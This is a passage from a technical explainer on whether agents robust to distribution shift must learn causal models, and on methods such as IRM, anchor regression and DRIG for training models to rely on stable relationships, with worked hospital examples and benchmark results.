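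So the recovery can work even with fairly careless agents, at least in tiny environments. But the experiment doesn't show that trained networks contain causal models, because Richens and Everitt computed the simulated agent's decisions from the true causal model.

### What the training data must contain

The theorems also limit what any training method can achieve. If a method could turn training data into low-regret policies for all these shifts, one could compute the causal graph from those policies, so the data must already have determined the graph. Ordinary records often don't contain enough information to determine it.

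In the infection example, records of who is vaccinated and who is infected could look the same whether vaccination affects infection or infection affects vaccination. Suppose the model is then told that everyone on a new ward has had the vaccine. If vaccination prevents infection, 30% of them are infected and the model should guess "healthy". If infection affects who turns up for vaccination, 60% are infected and it should guess "infected". Guessing "infected" risks a regret of 0.4 and guessing "healthy" risks 0.2, and more records of the same kind would not show which guess is right. Experiments could, and so could extra assumptions about the form of the relationship. Unlabelled data from the new setting can also help in some cases.

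If a supplier uses only observational data and promises near-optimal performance under every change in a large family, it is also claiming to have solved a causal discovery problem. This may be the most useful consequence for developers.

### How demanding are the assumptions?

The proofs assume that the decision does not affect anything else the utility depends on. This assumption suits a classifier whose label does not affect the patient, but not a controller that drives a car. Richens and Everitt say the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expected the result to hold without it.

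The best policy must also depend on the distribution of the environment. If it doesn't, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) explain in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, a policy that is optimal in one setting is optimal in all of them, and robustness requires no causal knowledge. For example, a pocket calculator gives the right answer whatever numbers people type, so it handles every shift in its inputs without a model of its users. Some diagnostic tasks may come close to this, if an image contains everything needed for the answer.

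The size of the family of shifts is a more serious limit. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the domain contains every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, but a hospital may care only about a new scanner, an older population and a change in prevalence. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still encode part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much. Later theory sometimes assumes robustness to the whole family. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls an agent "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal under every shift, but this definition isn't evidence that such agents exist.

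The family still leaves out new variables and changes in how cases are selected, such as the rule in the earlier example that admitted only films with at least 100 reviews to the dataset. Theorem 3 therefore doesn't guarantee that a causal model will help with those changes.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent is in effect told which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but has to work out how it affects the patients' diseases and symptoms without experimenting on them. Richens and Everitt argue that the theorem also applies to an agent that does well without being told, because that agent could be given the information and ignore it.

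The argument is valid, but few uninformed agents could meet the regret bound. In the infection example, a model that gets no information about the ward has to make the same prediction everywhere. That prediction will be wrong for every patient either on a ward where everyone is infected or on one where everyone is healthy.

### Adapting to a shift or using one rule everywhere

This matters for counterfactual robustness because a model can keep acceptable accuracy under many changes without adapting to any of them. In the scanner example, the rule that uses only the clinical sign is right for 80% of patients in both hospitals, even though it contains no information about scanners.

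However, its regret is 0.1 in both hospitals. Following the marker gives 90% accuracy in the training hospital. In the new hospital, the marker is wrong for 90% of patients, so a model that has this information could do the opposite of what the marker suggests and also be right for 90%. To have low regret in both hospitals, a model needs information about how the marker relates to the disease after each shift and must change its policy accordingly.

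A safety case that requires at least 75% accuracy in both hospitals can therefore rely on the fixed rule. The developer may need causal knowledge to choose that rule, but the rule does not have to contain a causal model. The theorems also do not settle whether predictors restricted to causal features outperform ordinary ones on real data.

### Does the agent reason causally?

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that an observer can compute the causal model from the policy. A lookup table that listed the best guess for every value of q in the infection example would meet this description, because its entries would change at 5/7, 5/9 and 5/6. The table would do no causal reasoning and need not contain anything that looks like a graph.

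Researchers have to examine or alter a network's internal workings to learn how it reaches its decisions. Richens and Everitt cite one such experiment, on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers changed the network's internal representation of the board, and its predictions changed to fit the altered position. A theorem about policies alone cannot provide this kind of evidence about what the network uses.

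The recovered model is also limited to questions about interventions. As in the drug trial described earlier, the observer learns only rates for whole groups, and can't tell whether a particular healthy, vaccinated patient would have been infected without the vaccine. This can be true even when the agent is optimal under every shift in the theorem.

### When decisions affect the environment

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove the assumption that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. In one example from their workshop paper, an agent controls a sprinkler. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. The agent earns utility for wet grass and loses some for using water. They also give conditions under which an observer can use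 one robust agent to recover the full model and then compute optimal policies for other agents in the same environment.

The recovery still uses optimal policies under the shifts. In the workshop version, Ceriscioli and Mohan also assume that the observer knows the utility function, the variables surrounding the decision, the arrows among them, and how the decision's immediate effects come about. In the sprinkler example, the observer must already know how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, and recovers only the probability of each month and the probability of rain in each. A safety assessor may most need to check the direct effect of an agent's actions, but this method requires knowing it in advance.

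### When the goals vary instead of the environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the family of shifts altogether. Their agent acts in a single, unchanging environment but has to pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. From its policy, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

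√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is one half and n is 101, the error is at most 7 percentage points for a perfect agent, and at most 10 points for an agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect one.

The proof again relies on finding the point where a choice flips. Suppose a robot's grip works 70% of the time. The observer offers it a choice of two goals: turn left and then have the grip succeed at most k times in 100 attempts, or turn right and then have it succeed more than k times. A capable robot will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its first move switches from right to left as k rises past about 70.

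This result requires long sequences. Richens and colleagues also prove that when an agent must reach its goals immediately after its first action, it can be optimal even if nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its policy. A diagnostic model that gives one answer per patient pursues no long goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Because the theorem assumes an environment that never changes, the recovered model describes the effects of the agent's own actions and need not cover what would happen if somebody replaced the scanner.

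The original proof assumed that the agent sees the full state of the environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided that δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't act at random, much simpler goals suffice, each with only two alternatives.

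Cifuentes explains that the extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks identical to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can reach one without knowing that it has. After the first move, acting at random is optimal, so the agent only has to calculate which goal is likelier. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could act optimally without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

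### When nobody tells the agent what has changed

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, drop the assumption that the agent knows which shift it faces. Their agent sees only its own history and must infer the shift from it. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, and good policies in both pass through that state, a sufficiently good agent's memory must differ between the environments when it reaches that state.

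This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that the model contains a causal model, since the memory only has to distinguish environments that call for different actions. Yamin and colleagues also show that an observer can decode the local effects of actions from the memory, but for this they have to add the assumption that the memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would serve a set of extra test goals.

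They illustrate both results with a small maze in which a corridor ends in a fork. In half the episodes, the controls for up and down are swapped, and the agent is not told. Always choosing the same control at the fork would succeed half the time. An agent without memory succeeded in only 19% of episodes, often because it dithered at the fork. Agents with memory reached 75% to 88%, and a memoryless agent that was told whether the controls were swapped reached 100%.

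Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell from each agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, it did no better than chance for any agent, because nothing in the corridor reveals the answer. After an agent with memory had tried one arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time. For the memoryless agent, it stayed at 50%. The agents had to remember only a single fact about their controls, so the experiment supports the claim about memory but gives little evidence about whether agents in richer environments learn a full causal model.

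## How can a model be trained to rely on stable relationships?

A developer usually can't tell a model what has changed at each new site, so most training methods look for a single rule that stays accurate across sites. To find a more stable rule than ordinary training does, the developer needs extra information, which can come from comparing several environments, from a known causal graph, from deliberately changing the data, or from an assumption about how prediction errors behave.

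### What two hospitals can reveal

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 patients from each of two hospitals, and half the patients in each are ill. A clinical sign correctly indicates whether a patient is ill 80% of the time in both hospitals. A scanner marker does so 95% of the time in hospital A and 75% in hospital B. As in the earlier scanner example, the sign and the marker are independent among ill patients and among healthy patients.

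| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and marker both right | 760 | 600 | 1,360 |
| Marker right, sign wrong | 190 | 150 | 340 |
| Marker wrong, sign right | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 | 60 |

In the pooled data, the marker is right for 85% of patients and the sign for 80%. When they disagree, the marker is right for 340 patients and wrong for 240, so a model trained in the ordinary way relies on the marker and, as before, will fail wherever the marker is usually wrong.

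The developer can see the problem by keeping each hospital's data separate. A patient with the marker has a 95% chance of being ill in hospital A and a 75% chance in hospital B, but a patient with the sign has an 80% chance in both. *Invariant Risk Minimization* points out that the common practice of shuffling together data from different sources destroys this information.

The comparison works only because the marker's reliability varies within the training data. If the marker agreed 85% of the time in both hospitals, it would look as stable as the sign and more accurate. Comparing the two hospitals could not then expose it, however many patients they supplied.

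A comparison can also make a stable relationship look unstable. If fewer of hospital B's patients were ill, patients with the sign would have a lower risk there, as under the label shift described earlier, even if ill patients showed the sign just as often at both hospitals.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned such comparisons into a statistical procedure. They assume that the outcome depends on some of the input variables through the same function, with the same distribution of noise, in every environment. Anything else may change, but nothing may intervene on the outcome itself. If so, the outcome's distribution given all its direct causes is the same everywhere. The procedure has three steps:

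1. Fit a regression of the outcome on every possible subset of the inputs.
2. Test whether the coefficients or the errors differ between environments, and discard the subset if they do.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

If each test wrongly discards a valid subset at most 5% of the time, the procedure reports only direct causes with a probability of at least 95%. This is because the true set of causes passes its own test at least 95% of the time, and when it does, a variable outside it can't appear in every subset that passes.

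The drawback is that the procedure often returns no variables. In the two-hospital example, the subset containing only the sign passes the test, and every subset containing the marker fails. The empty subset also passes, because half the patients in each hospital are ill. It has no variable in common with any other subset, so the procedure returns none. This result is correct here, because the sign is a symptom of the disease and not a cause.

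A risk factor could give a different result. Suppose 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers are ill in both hospitals, but 50% of patients smoke in one hospital and 20% in the other. The overall illness rates are then 20% and 14%, so the empty subset fails. The subset containing only smoking passes, and if the subset containing only the marker fails, the procedure reports smoking.

The procedure never reports a cause when there is only one environment, because the empty subset always passes. But the developer doesn't need to know what differs between environments, and can create them by splitting one dataset on a variable that the outcome cannot have influenced, such as one that staff recorded before the illness began.

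The guarantee fails if the outcome's own mechanism changes, for example because a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis. A hidden common cause can also break it. Checking every subset of variables soon becomes impractical, since 30 variables have more than a billion subsets. Images pose another problem, because single pixels are not plausible causes of a diagnosis.

### Invariant risk minimisation

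Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was designed for such data. A neural network first turns the input X into a representation Φ(X), and a classifier w then makes a prediction from it. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ) over the training environments, where w must be the best classifier on top of Φ in every one of them.

In the example, a representation that keeps only the marker violates the condition, because the best classifier assigns a marked patient a 95% risk in hospital A and a 75% risk in hospital B. A representation that keeps only the sign meets the condition. An empty representation, which gives everyone a 50% risk, also meets it but has a higher loss.

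Unlike invariant causal prediction, IRM tolerates differences in the amount of noise between environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives an example in which an outcome Y equals its cause X₁ plus noise, and another variable X₂ equals Y plus a little separate noise. The noise in Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both variables gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. A regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both, so IRM accepts it, even though the average squared error doubles from 10 to 20. Peters and colleagues' invariant causal prediction would reject X₁ because the size of the errors differs between environments.

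The exact objective is hard to compute, because every candidate representation requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)²].

Here w is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the model's output. If changing w slightly would lower the loss in some environment, the model isn't optimal there and the penalty is positive. The developer has to choose λ, the weight on the penalty, without data from the new hospital.

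In the example, we can code "ill" as +1 and "healthy" as −1, code the sign and marker the same way, and use half the squared error as the loss. The multiple of the marker that best predicts illness is 0.9 in hospital A, 0.5 in hospital B and 0.7 in the pooled data. At 0.7, the slopes are −0.14 in hospital A and +0.14 in hospital B, so the total penalty is about 0.039. The best multiple of the sign is 0.6 in both hospitals, so its penalty is zero. The marker's total loss is 0.51 and the sign's is 0.64, so of these two rules, the sign has the lower objective once λ exceeds about 3.3.

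Colored MNIST, the digit task described earlier, tests the method on images. Colour is a better guide to the label than shape in both training environments, but it is usually wrong in the test environment. The IRM paper reports these average accuracies over ten runs:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
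| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised test accuracy by about 50. Its accuracy still fell four points between training and test, compared with half a point for the network that saw only grey images, so it still used colour a little. According to the paper, this was because too few images received highly confident predictions to detect small differences between environments at those extremes.

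This is good evidence that IRM can work when its assumptions hold. The task was built to meet them, with an unstable feature that varies between training environments and a stable one that doesn't. But according to the paper, methods that match the distribution of representations within each class could in principle do equally well here, because digits and labels are equally common in every environment.

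### Equalising errors or minimising the worst one

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, discuss several alternatives to IRM. One is risk extrapolation, which penalises differences in error between environments directly:

average error + λ × variance of the errors across environments.

In the two-hospital example, the marker rule's error rates are 5% and 25%, with an average of 15% and a variance of 0.01. The sign's are both 20%, with a variance of zero. The sign therefore has the lower total once λ exceeds 5. (In practice, training uses a smooth loss instead of the error rate.)

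Risk extrapolation assumes that the stable rule is about equally accurate in every environment. This assumption fails in the example with X₁ and X₂, where the causal rule's squared error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Likewise, if one hospital has blurrier images, the clinical sign will be harder to see there. A strong penalty can then favour a rule that does worse at the hospital with good images, because its errors are more even across hospitals.

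Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest error across groups the developer defines. With the two hospitals as groups, the marker's largest error is 25% and the sign's is 20%, so group DRO picks the sign. But if the marker agreed 82% of the time in hospital B, its largest error would be 18% and group DRO would pick it, even though its reliability would still vary between hospitals. The method protects only against mixtures of the groups in the training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, under technical conditions, a solution to such a worst-case problem also solves an ordinary training problem with different weights on the environments. Reweighting alone can't remove a feature that helps in every environment.

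The choice of groups can make a large difference. Suppose the developer knows about the marker and groups patients by both disease and marker. One group is then ill patients without a marker, and the marker rule is wrong for all of them, while the sign's error is 20% in every group. This works even if the marker matches the disease 85% of the time in both hospitals, but someone has to identify the marker and label it in every image.

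### How many environments does IRM need?

Rosenfeld and colleagues studied a model with stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and environmental features, whose relation to the label can change between environments. They assumed unlimited data from each environment. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, invariant risk minimization (IRM) is guaranteed to find the best stable predictor only when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses environmental features meets IRM's condition and has a lower training error than the best stable predictor. Such a predictor may even use environmental features alone.

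IRM can accept unstable features when their variations across the training environments cancel out. Suppose that illness raises one scanner measurement by three units in hospital A and one unit in hospital B, and raises a second measurement by one unit in A and three in B. Neither measurement is stable, but their sum rises by four units in both hospitals. If the measurements are equally noisy, the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both, so IRM accepts it. That classifier would fail in a new hospital where both measurements fell with illness. Training on a third hospital, where each measurement rose by one unit, would have revealed that the sum was unstable.

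Colored MNIST has one unstable feature and two training environments, which is enough under this limit. Real X-rays may differ between hospitals in contrast, sharpness, labels, position and many other features. If 50 such features vary independently, the linear theory requires at least 51 hospitals.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' non-linear result is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that uses only the stable features when a case resembles the training environments and otherwise behaves like an ordinarily trained model. With many environmental features, this predictor matches the best stable one on all but a tiny share of the training data, and IRM's penalty for it is almost zero. In an environment far enough from those in training, it nearly always behaves like the ordinarily trained model, and it is wrong almost every time if the unstable correlations have reversed. They extend their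 results to risk extrapolation and similar methods.

The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that a network will learn it. It does refute the idea that a low penalty in training guarantees good performance in conditions far from the training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the guarantee would hold if the training environments covered the whole range of possible conditions, but ordinary training would then do about as well.

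### The gap between IRM's principle and its penalty

Turning the dial is a weaker test than asking whether any other classifier would do better. Kamath and colleagues show that this matters even with two binary features and unlimited data. In hospital terms, suppose the sign agrees with the disease 90% of the time everywhere and the marker agrees 80% of the time in one training hospital and 75% in the other. They calculated the loss of each method's solution there and in a new hospital where the marker agrees 10% of the time:

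| | First training hospital | Second training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM's principle | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero slope, as in IRMv1's penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The principle produces a predictor that uses only the sign. The slope-based version produces one that also uses the marker and does worse in the new hospital than a predictor trained in the ordinary way. This second predictor is overconfident when the sign and marker agree and underconfident when they conflict. In each training hospital, the contributions of these two errors to the slope cancel exactly, so the slope is zero.

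All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, which follow the sign, so they are all 90% accurate in every hospital. The harm is limited to their confidence scores, but it would still matter if doctors used those scores to decide whom to treat first.

Solving the equations for squared error shows that this loophole exists only if the sign agrees with the disease more than about 85% of the time. It therefore doesn't affect Colored MNIST, where the stable feature agrees with the label 75% of the time, or the earlier example, where it agrees 80% of the time. When the loophole exists, adding training hospitals doesn't close it, because the same predictor has zero slope however often the marker agrees with the disease.

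Kamath and colleagues also found that IRM is extremely fragile when data is limited. A sign that agrees with the label 80% of the time overall might agree in 79% of one hospital's sample and 81% of another's. A strict requirement that the same classifier be best for both samples would then exclude even this stable sign. Developers therefore have to tolerate some difference, but that tolerance can also let in an unstable feature whose differences happen to be small.

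How well the requirement of a shared optimum works also depends on what the model optimises. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, studied an objective that arranges each class along its own direction in the representation. They added a condition like IRM's and proved that a representation based entirely on an unstable feature can still meet it in every training environment. If the feature's relation to the label reverses, a classifier using this representation can be wrong almost every time. In their experiment on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, a network trained on the objective without the added condition recognised only 10.9% of waterbirds on land backgrounds.

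### Choosing how large a shift to insure against

The methods so far aim to drop unstable features completely, which is wasteful if the next hospital will differ only slightly. Anchor regression lets the developer choose a compromise. An anchor is a variable from outside the system that shifts the data, such as the hospital or the year. The method splits the prediction error into a part that the anchor explains and a remainder, and minimises

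average squared remainder + γ × average squared anchor part.

If the anchor is the hospital, the anchor part is the average error in each hospital. At γ = 1 the method is ordinary regression, and larger values put more weight on errors that differ between hospitals. As Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, in a linear causal model the solution has the lowest worst-case error over a set of future shifts. These shifts have the same directions as those in training, and their squared size can be up to γ times as large, so setting γ = 9 protects against shifts up to three times as large as those in the data.

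A small example shows the cost of the insurance. Suppose a disease's severity averages zero and has a variance of 1 in two hospitals of equal size. A machine reports the severity plus 1 in one hospital and minus 1 in the other. A model predicts severity as b times the reading. The objective is then (1 − b)² + γb², which is smallest at b = 1/(1 + γ). The table gives the average squared error when the machine is off by 1, 3 or 10 units:

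| γ | b | Off by 1 | Off by 3 | Off by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 25.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| Infinite | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Severity causes the reading, so the causal solution ignores the reading, and its error stays the same however far off the machine is. But the model with γ = 9 is more accurate than the causal one until the machine is off by about 4.4 units, so a developer who expects only moderate shifts would get worse predictions by insisting on the causal solution.

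Choosing γ requires a judgement about how large the next shift will be, which can't be determined from the training data. The guarantee also covers only directions of change that appeared in training. If both machines had been off by the same amount, comparing them would not have revealed the offset. An infinite γ gives the causal solution only under certain conditions, including that the anchor affects only the inputs and that there are enough environments to separate the effects of all the inputs.

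Anchor regression detects shifts in averages. If one machine were noisier than the other but equally accurate on average, the average errors would match and the method would miss the difference. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, therefore proposed Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), which compares the full squared errors:

error in the reference environment + γ × average excess error across environments.

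DRIG fits only the reference environment at γ = 0 and the pooled data at γ = 1. Larger values of γ protect against stronger disturbances, including changes in variance, and under further conditions DRIG approaches the causal solution as γ grows. If only averages shift, DRIG is the same as anchor regression. Unlike many causal methods, it allows shifts to affect the outcome and hidden common causes. Its guarantee requires a linear causal model and a reference environment in which every kind of disturbance is at its smallest.

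Such an environment may not exist if every hospital has its own quirks. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this with a method that uses any two environments and assumes little more than finite variances. The predictor is linear, but the process behind the data need not be linear, or even causal. The method measures how the variances and correlations differ between the two environments, then defines a set of possible new environments that extends these differences by a factor γ. It minimises the largest error in that set, which has an exact formula. At γ = 0, the method is ordinary regression on the pooled data.

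Berarducci and colleagues separate robustness from causality more clearly than the earlier methods do. Their worst-case formula holds without any causal assumption, and they interpret the limit causally only if additional relationships stay constant across environments. The drawback of these weak assumptions is that the formula is informative about a new hospital only if that hospital belongs to the set. The set extends in few directions when it is built from two environments that differ in few ways.

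A developer with causal knowledge can specify more directly which shifts the model should withstand. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, criticise two common approaches. Methods that guard against every distribution within some distance of the training data include many changes that could never happen, and causal methods often guard against changes of unlimited size. In their method, an expert chooses which variables may shift, such as patients' age, and the size of each shift is limited. Training then minimises the model's worst error over these bounded shifts. The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no other variable in the graph influences the shifting ones.

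### Can one dataset be enough?

Many developers have data from only one hospital. Yang and colleagues (October 2026) replace the missing environments with synthetic ones. They assume that the outcome equals a causal function of the inputs plus noise that is independent of the function's value. The causal function's average squared error must then be the same for patients with low predictions as for those with high ones.

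The method checks this by weighting patients according to the model's own predictions. One synthetic environment might contain only patients with a predicted hospital stay of under three days, and another those with a predicted stay of up to ten days. If the model's error differs between these environments, a penalty pushes training towards a function whose error stays constant. A parameter λ again sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and stability.

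This is consistent with the earlier point that identical hospitals provide no information, because the extra information comes from the assumption about noise. If long hospital stays are naturally harder to predict than short ones, even the true causal function will have unequal errors, and the penalty will push the model away from it. Other functions can also have constant errors, so Yang and colleagues need a further condition to identify the causal one. For example, with jointly normal data, every ordinary regression has constant errors, whether its inputs are causes or effects.

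The method wouldn't solve the scanner-marker problem. A yes-or-no diagnosis can't equal a varying function plus independent noise, because the possible errors depend on the predicted value. The reweighting also leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, so the marker would still agree with the disease in every synthetic hospital. If several real environments are available, the developer can combine the penalty with DRIG, and each then protects against different shifts.

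### Removing unstable paths from a known graph

A causal graph can reveal a problem before anyone has data from a second hospital. *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) gives the example of a model that screens for meningitis, which can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure. The model's inputs are blood pressure and whether the patient takes beta blockers, which also lower it. Smoking raises the risk of meningitis and causes heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers, but smoking status isn't in the records.

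Beta blockers are therefore linked to meningitis in two ways. The link through smoking is unstable because prescribing habits differ between hospitals. The link through blood pressure is stable because the drug helps explain a low reading, and how it acts on the body doesn't depend on the hospital. A model that simply uses both inputs will learn a mixture of the two links.

Subbaswamy and Saria's first algorithm traces every path from the condition to the inputs and removes any input with an open unstable path. Here it removes beta blockers. But once the drug is no longer an input, blood pressure also carries information about prescribing, so the algorithm removes blood pressure too, leaving no inputs.

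Their solution is to estimate each patient's blood pressure as it would have been without the drug. If beta blockers lower pressure by 15 units and a treated patient has a reading of 95, the adjusted value is 110. This counterfactual value no longer depends on the prescribing policy but still falls when a patient has meningitis, so the model can use it safely. In simulations and on real data, models built this way kept their accuracy better in new settings and often outperformed ordinary models there, though they were somewhat less accurate in the original setting.

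The method needs a correct graph of which mechanisms may change. It also assumes that the drug's effect adds to other effects. If beta blockers lowered blood pressure by 15 units in healthy patients but by 30 in patients with meningitis, subtracting a fixed amount would give the wrong value for the patients who matter most.

### Editing the training data

A developer who knows about an irrelevant factor can also break its correlation with the outcome by adding counterfactually edited examples. Suppose the marker agrees with the disease 85% of the time in both training hospitals, so comparing the hospitals can't expose it. For every image, an editor adds a copy with the marker switched and the diagnosis unchanged. The marker then agrees with the disease in 85% of the originals and 15% of the copies, or 50% overall. The sign still agrees with the disease in 80% of both, so a model trained in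 the ordinary way on the enlarged dataset will rely on the sign.

Editors can also change the relevant factor and the label together, for example by replacing a malignant lesion with a benign one and leaving everything else unchanged. This teaches the model which differences should change its prediction. The independence penalties described earlier serve a similar purpose without edited copies, but they require a label for the irrelevant factor.

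Edited data help only with factors that somebody has thought of. If image sharpness also predicts the disease, removing the marker's correlation with it may make the model rely on sharpness instead. The edits must also avoid creating a new marker, which would happen if editors altered only the images of ill patients and left a faint smudge on each one.

Real experiments can also break correlations, but experimental data are usually scarce. In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) tested whether a small amount is enough. They generated 40,000 points in the shape of a windmill. One yes-or-no variable determined which blades a point was on, and another determined its distance from the centre. They set the second variable equal to the first for 99% of the points and at random for the remaining 400.

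An ordinarily trained network identified the first variable with 99.97% accuracy when the two variables agreed as usual, but with only 58.56% accuracy when the second was random. It had relied on distance, which is easier to learn than the curved edges of the blades. Giving the 400 clean points as much combined weight as all the others raised accuracy in the random case to 68.65% but lowered it in the usual case to 93.24%. A few clean examples can therefore have little effect among many misleading ones, even with extra weight.

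Sreekumar and Boddeti's method, RepLIn, uses the fact that random assignment makes the two variables independent. It penalises any statistical dependence between the network's internal features for one variable and its features for the other, but only on the experimental points. They prove that, for linear models, enforcing this independence lowers the error on experimental data if those data make up a large enough share of the training set. The developer has to know which variable the experimenters set and which variables normally cause it, but not the rest of the causal graph.

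## Do these methods beat ordinary training on real data?

Methods such as IRM and risk extrapolation work on examples built to meet their assumptions. Neither they nor models that use only the causes of the outcome have often beaten ordinary training on data from real hospitals, surveys and cameras. In the main replies, researchers accept these results but dispute what they mean, in particular whether the datasets contain the kind of change the methods guard against.

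### The first large comparisons

Before 2020, researchers tested new methods under such different conditions that nobody could tell how much of a reported gain came from the method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore introduced DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets, each with several environments. In the PACS dataset, for example, the environments are photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The paper compared nine algorithms under equal conditions and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art across all seven datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

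Tuning is a large part of the problem. In the earlier example with two training hospitals, the unstable scanner marker was right for 85% of patients on average and the stable clinical sign for 80%. A developer who picks λ, the weight on IRM's penalty, by accuracy on held-out patients from both hospitals will therefore get a model that follows the marker. Testing on one hospital at a time doesn't help, because the marker's average stays the same. Only a developer who compares each rule's accuracy at the hospital where it does worse, as group DRO does, will choose the sign. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a strategy for such choices is incomplete.

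Researchers had commonly tuned their methods for Colored MNIST, the digit task with misleading colours, on the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the gains on this task disappeared without access to the test environment, according to Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*.

WILDS, a benchmark by Koh and colleagues, collects naturally occurring shifts in satellite images, tissue slides, molecules and text. According to Zhang and colleagues, the WILDS team tested IRM and Deep CORAL, which aligns the averages and covariances of a network's internal features across environments. Neither method improved on ordinary training on any of the seven datasets in the first version of WILDS, which now has ten. On detecting tumours in tissue slides, both scored more than ten percentage points lower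 than ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary training and seven other algorithms on chest X-rays from four sites and intensive-care records from four regions. On the X-rays, no method gave consistent, significant gains over ordinary training. They also added spurious correlations to the data to find out when the methods would help. One came from an extra column that copied the correct answer with some values flipped. In one version, 0%, 10% and 20% of the values were wrong in the three training environments, and 90% were wrong in the test environment. The methods did slightly better than ordinary training in some of these scenarios, but only when the spurious correlation was strong.

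TableShift, which Gardner and colleagues released in 2023, extended such comparisons to tables of survey answers and medical records, with similar results.

Miller and colleagues (2021) reported that models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have higher OOD accuracy too, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. The pattern concerns the ranking of models, so it doesn't rule out large losses. Every model could lose 20 points of accuracy at a new hospital, and the best one could still be the best. Where the pattern holds, the simplest way to improve accuracy at a new hospital is to train a model that is more accurate on the data at hand, so a penalty that lowers in-distribution accuracy is hard to justify.

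### Sixteen tasks with causal and non-causal inputs

These benchmarks compared training methods. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea behind many of those methods, that a model will hold up better in a new environment if it uses only causes of the outcome.

The researchers used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tabular data, 14 of them from TableShift. The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models in some environments and tested them in another. For example, models trained on data from other parts of the United States had to predict whether people in New England had a high income. The hospital mortality models were tested on patients with Medicare, the American public insurance for people who are 65 or older or have certain disabilities.

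For each task, Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs (also called features) after consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner:

- **Causal:** the input almost certainly affects the outcome, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.
- **Arguably causal:** this wider set includes all the causal inputs, inputs that both affect the outcome and may be affected by it, and inputs that plausibly affect it.
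- **Anti-causal:** the outcome almost certainly affects the input, and the reverse is hard to argue.

For diabetes, the causal inputs were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people eat. High blood pressure was anti-causal. The sets differed greatly in size:
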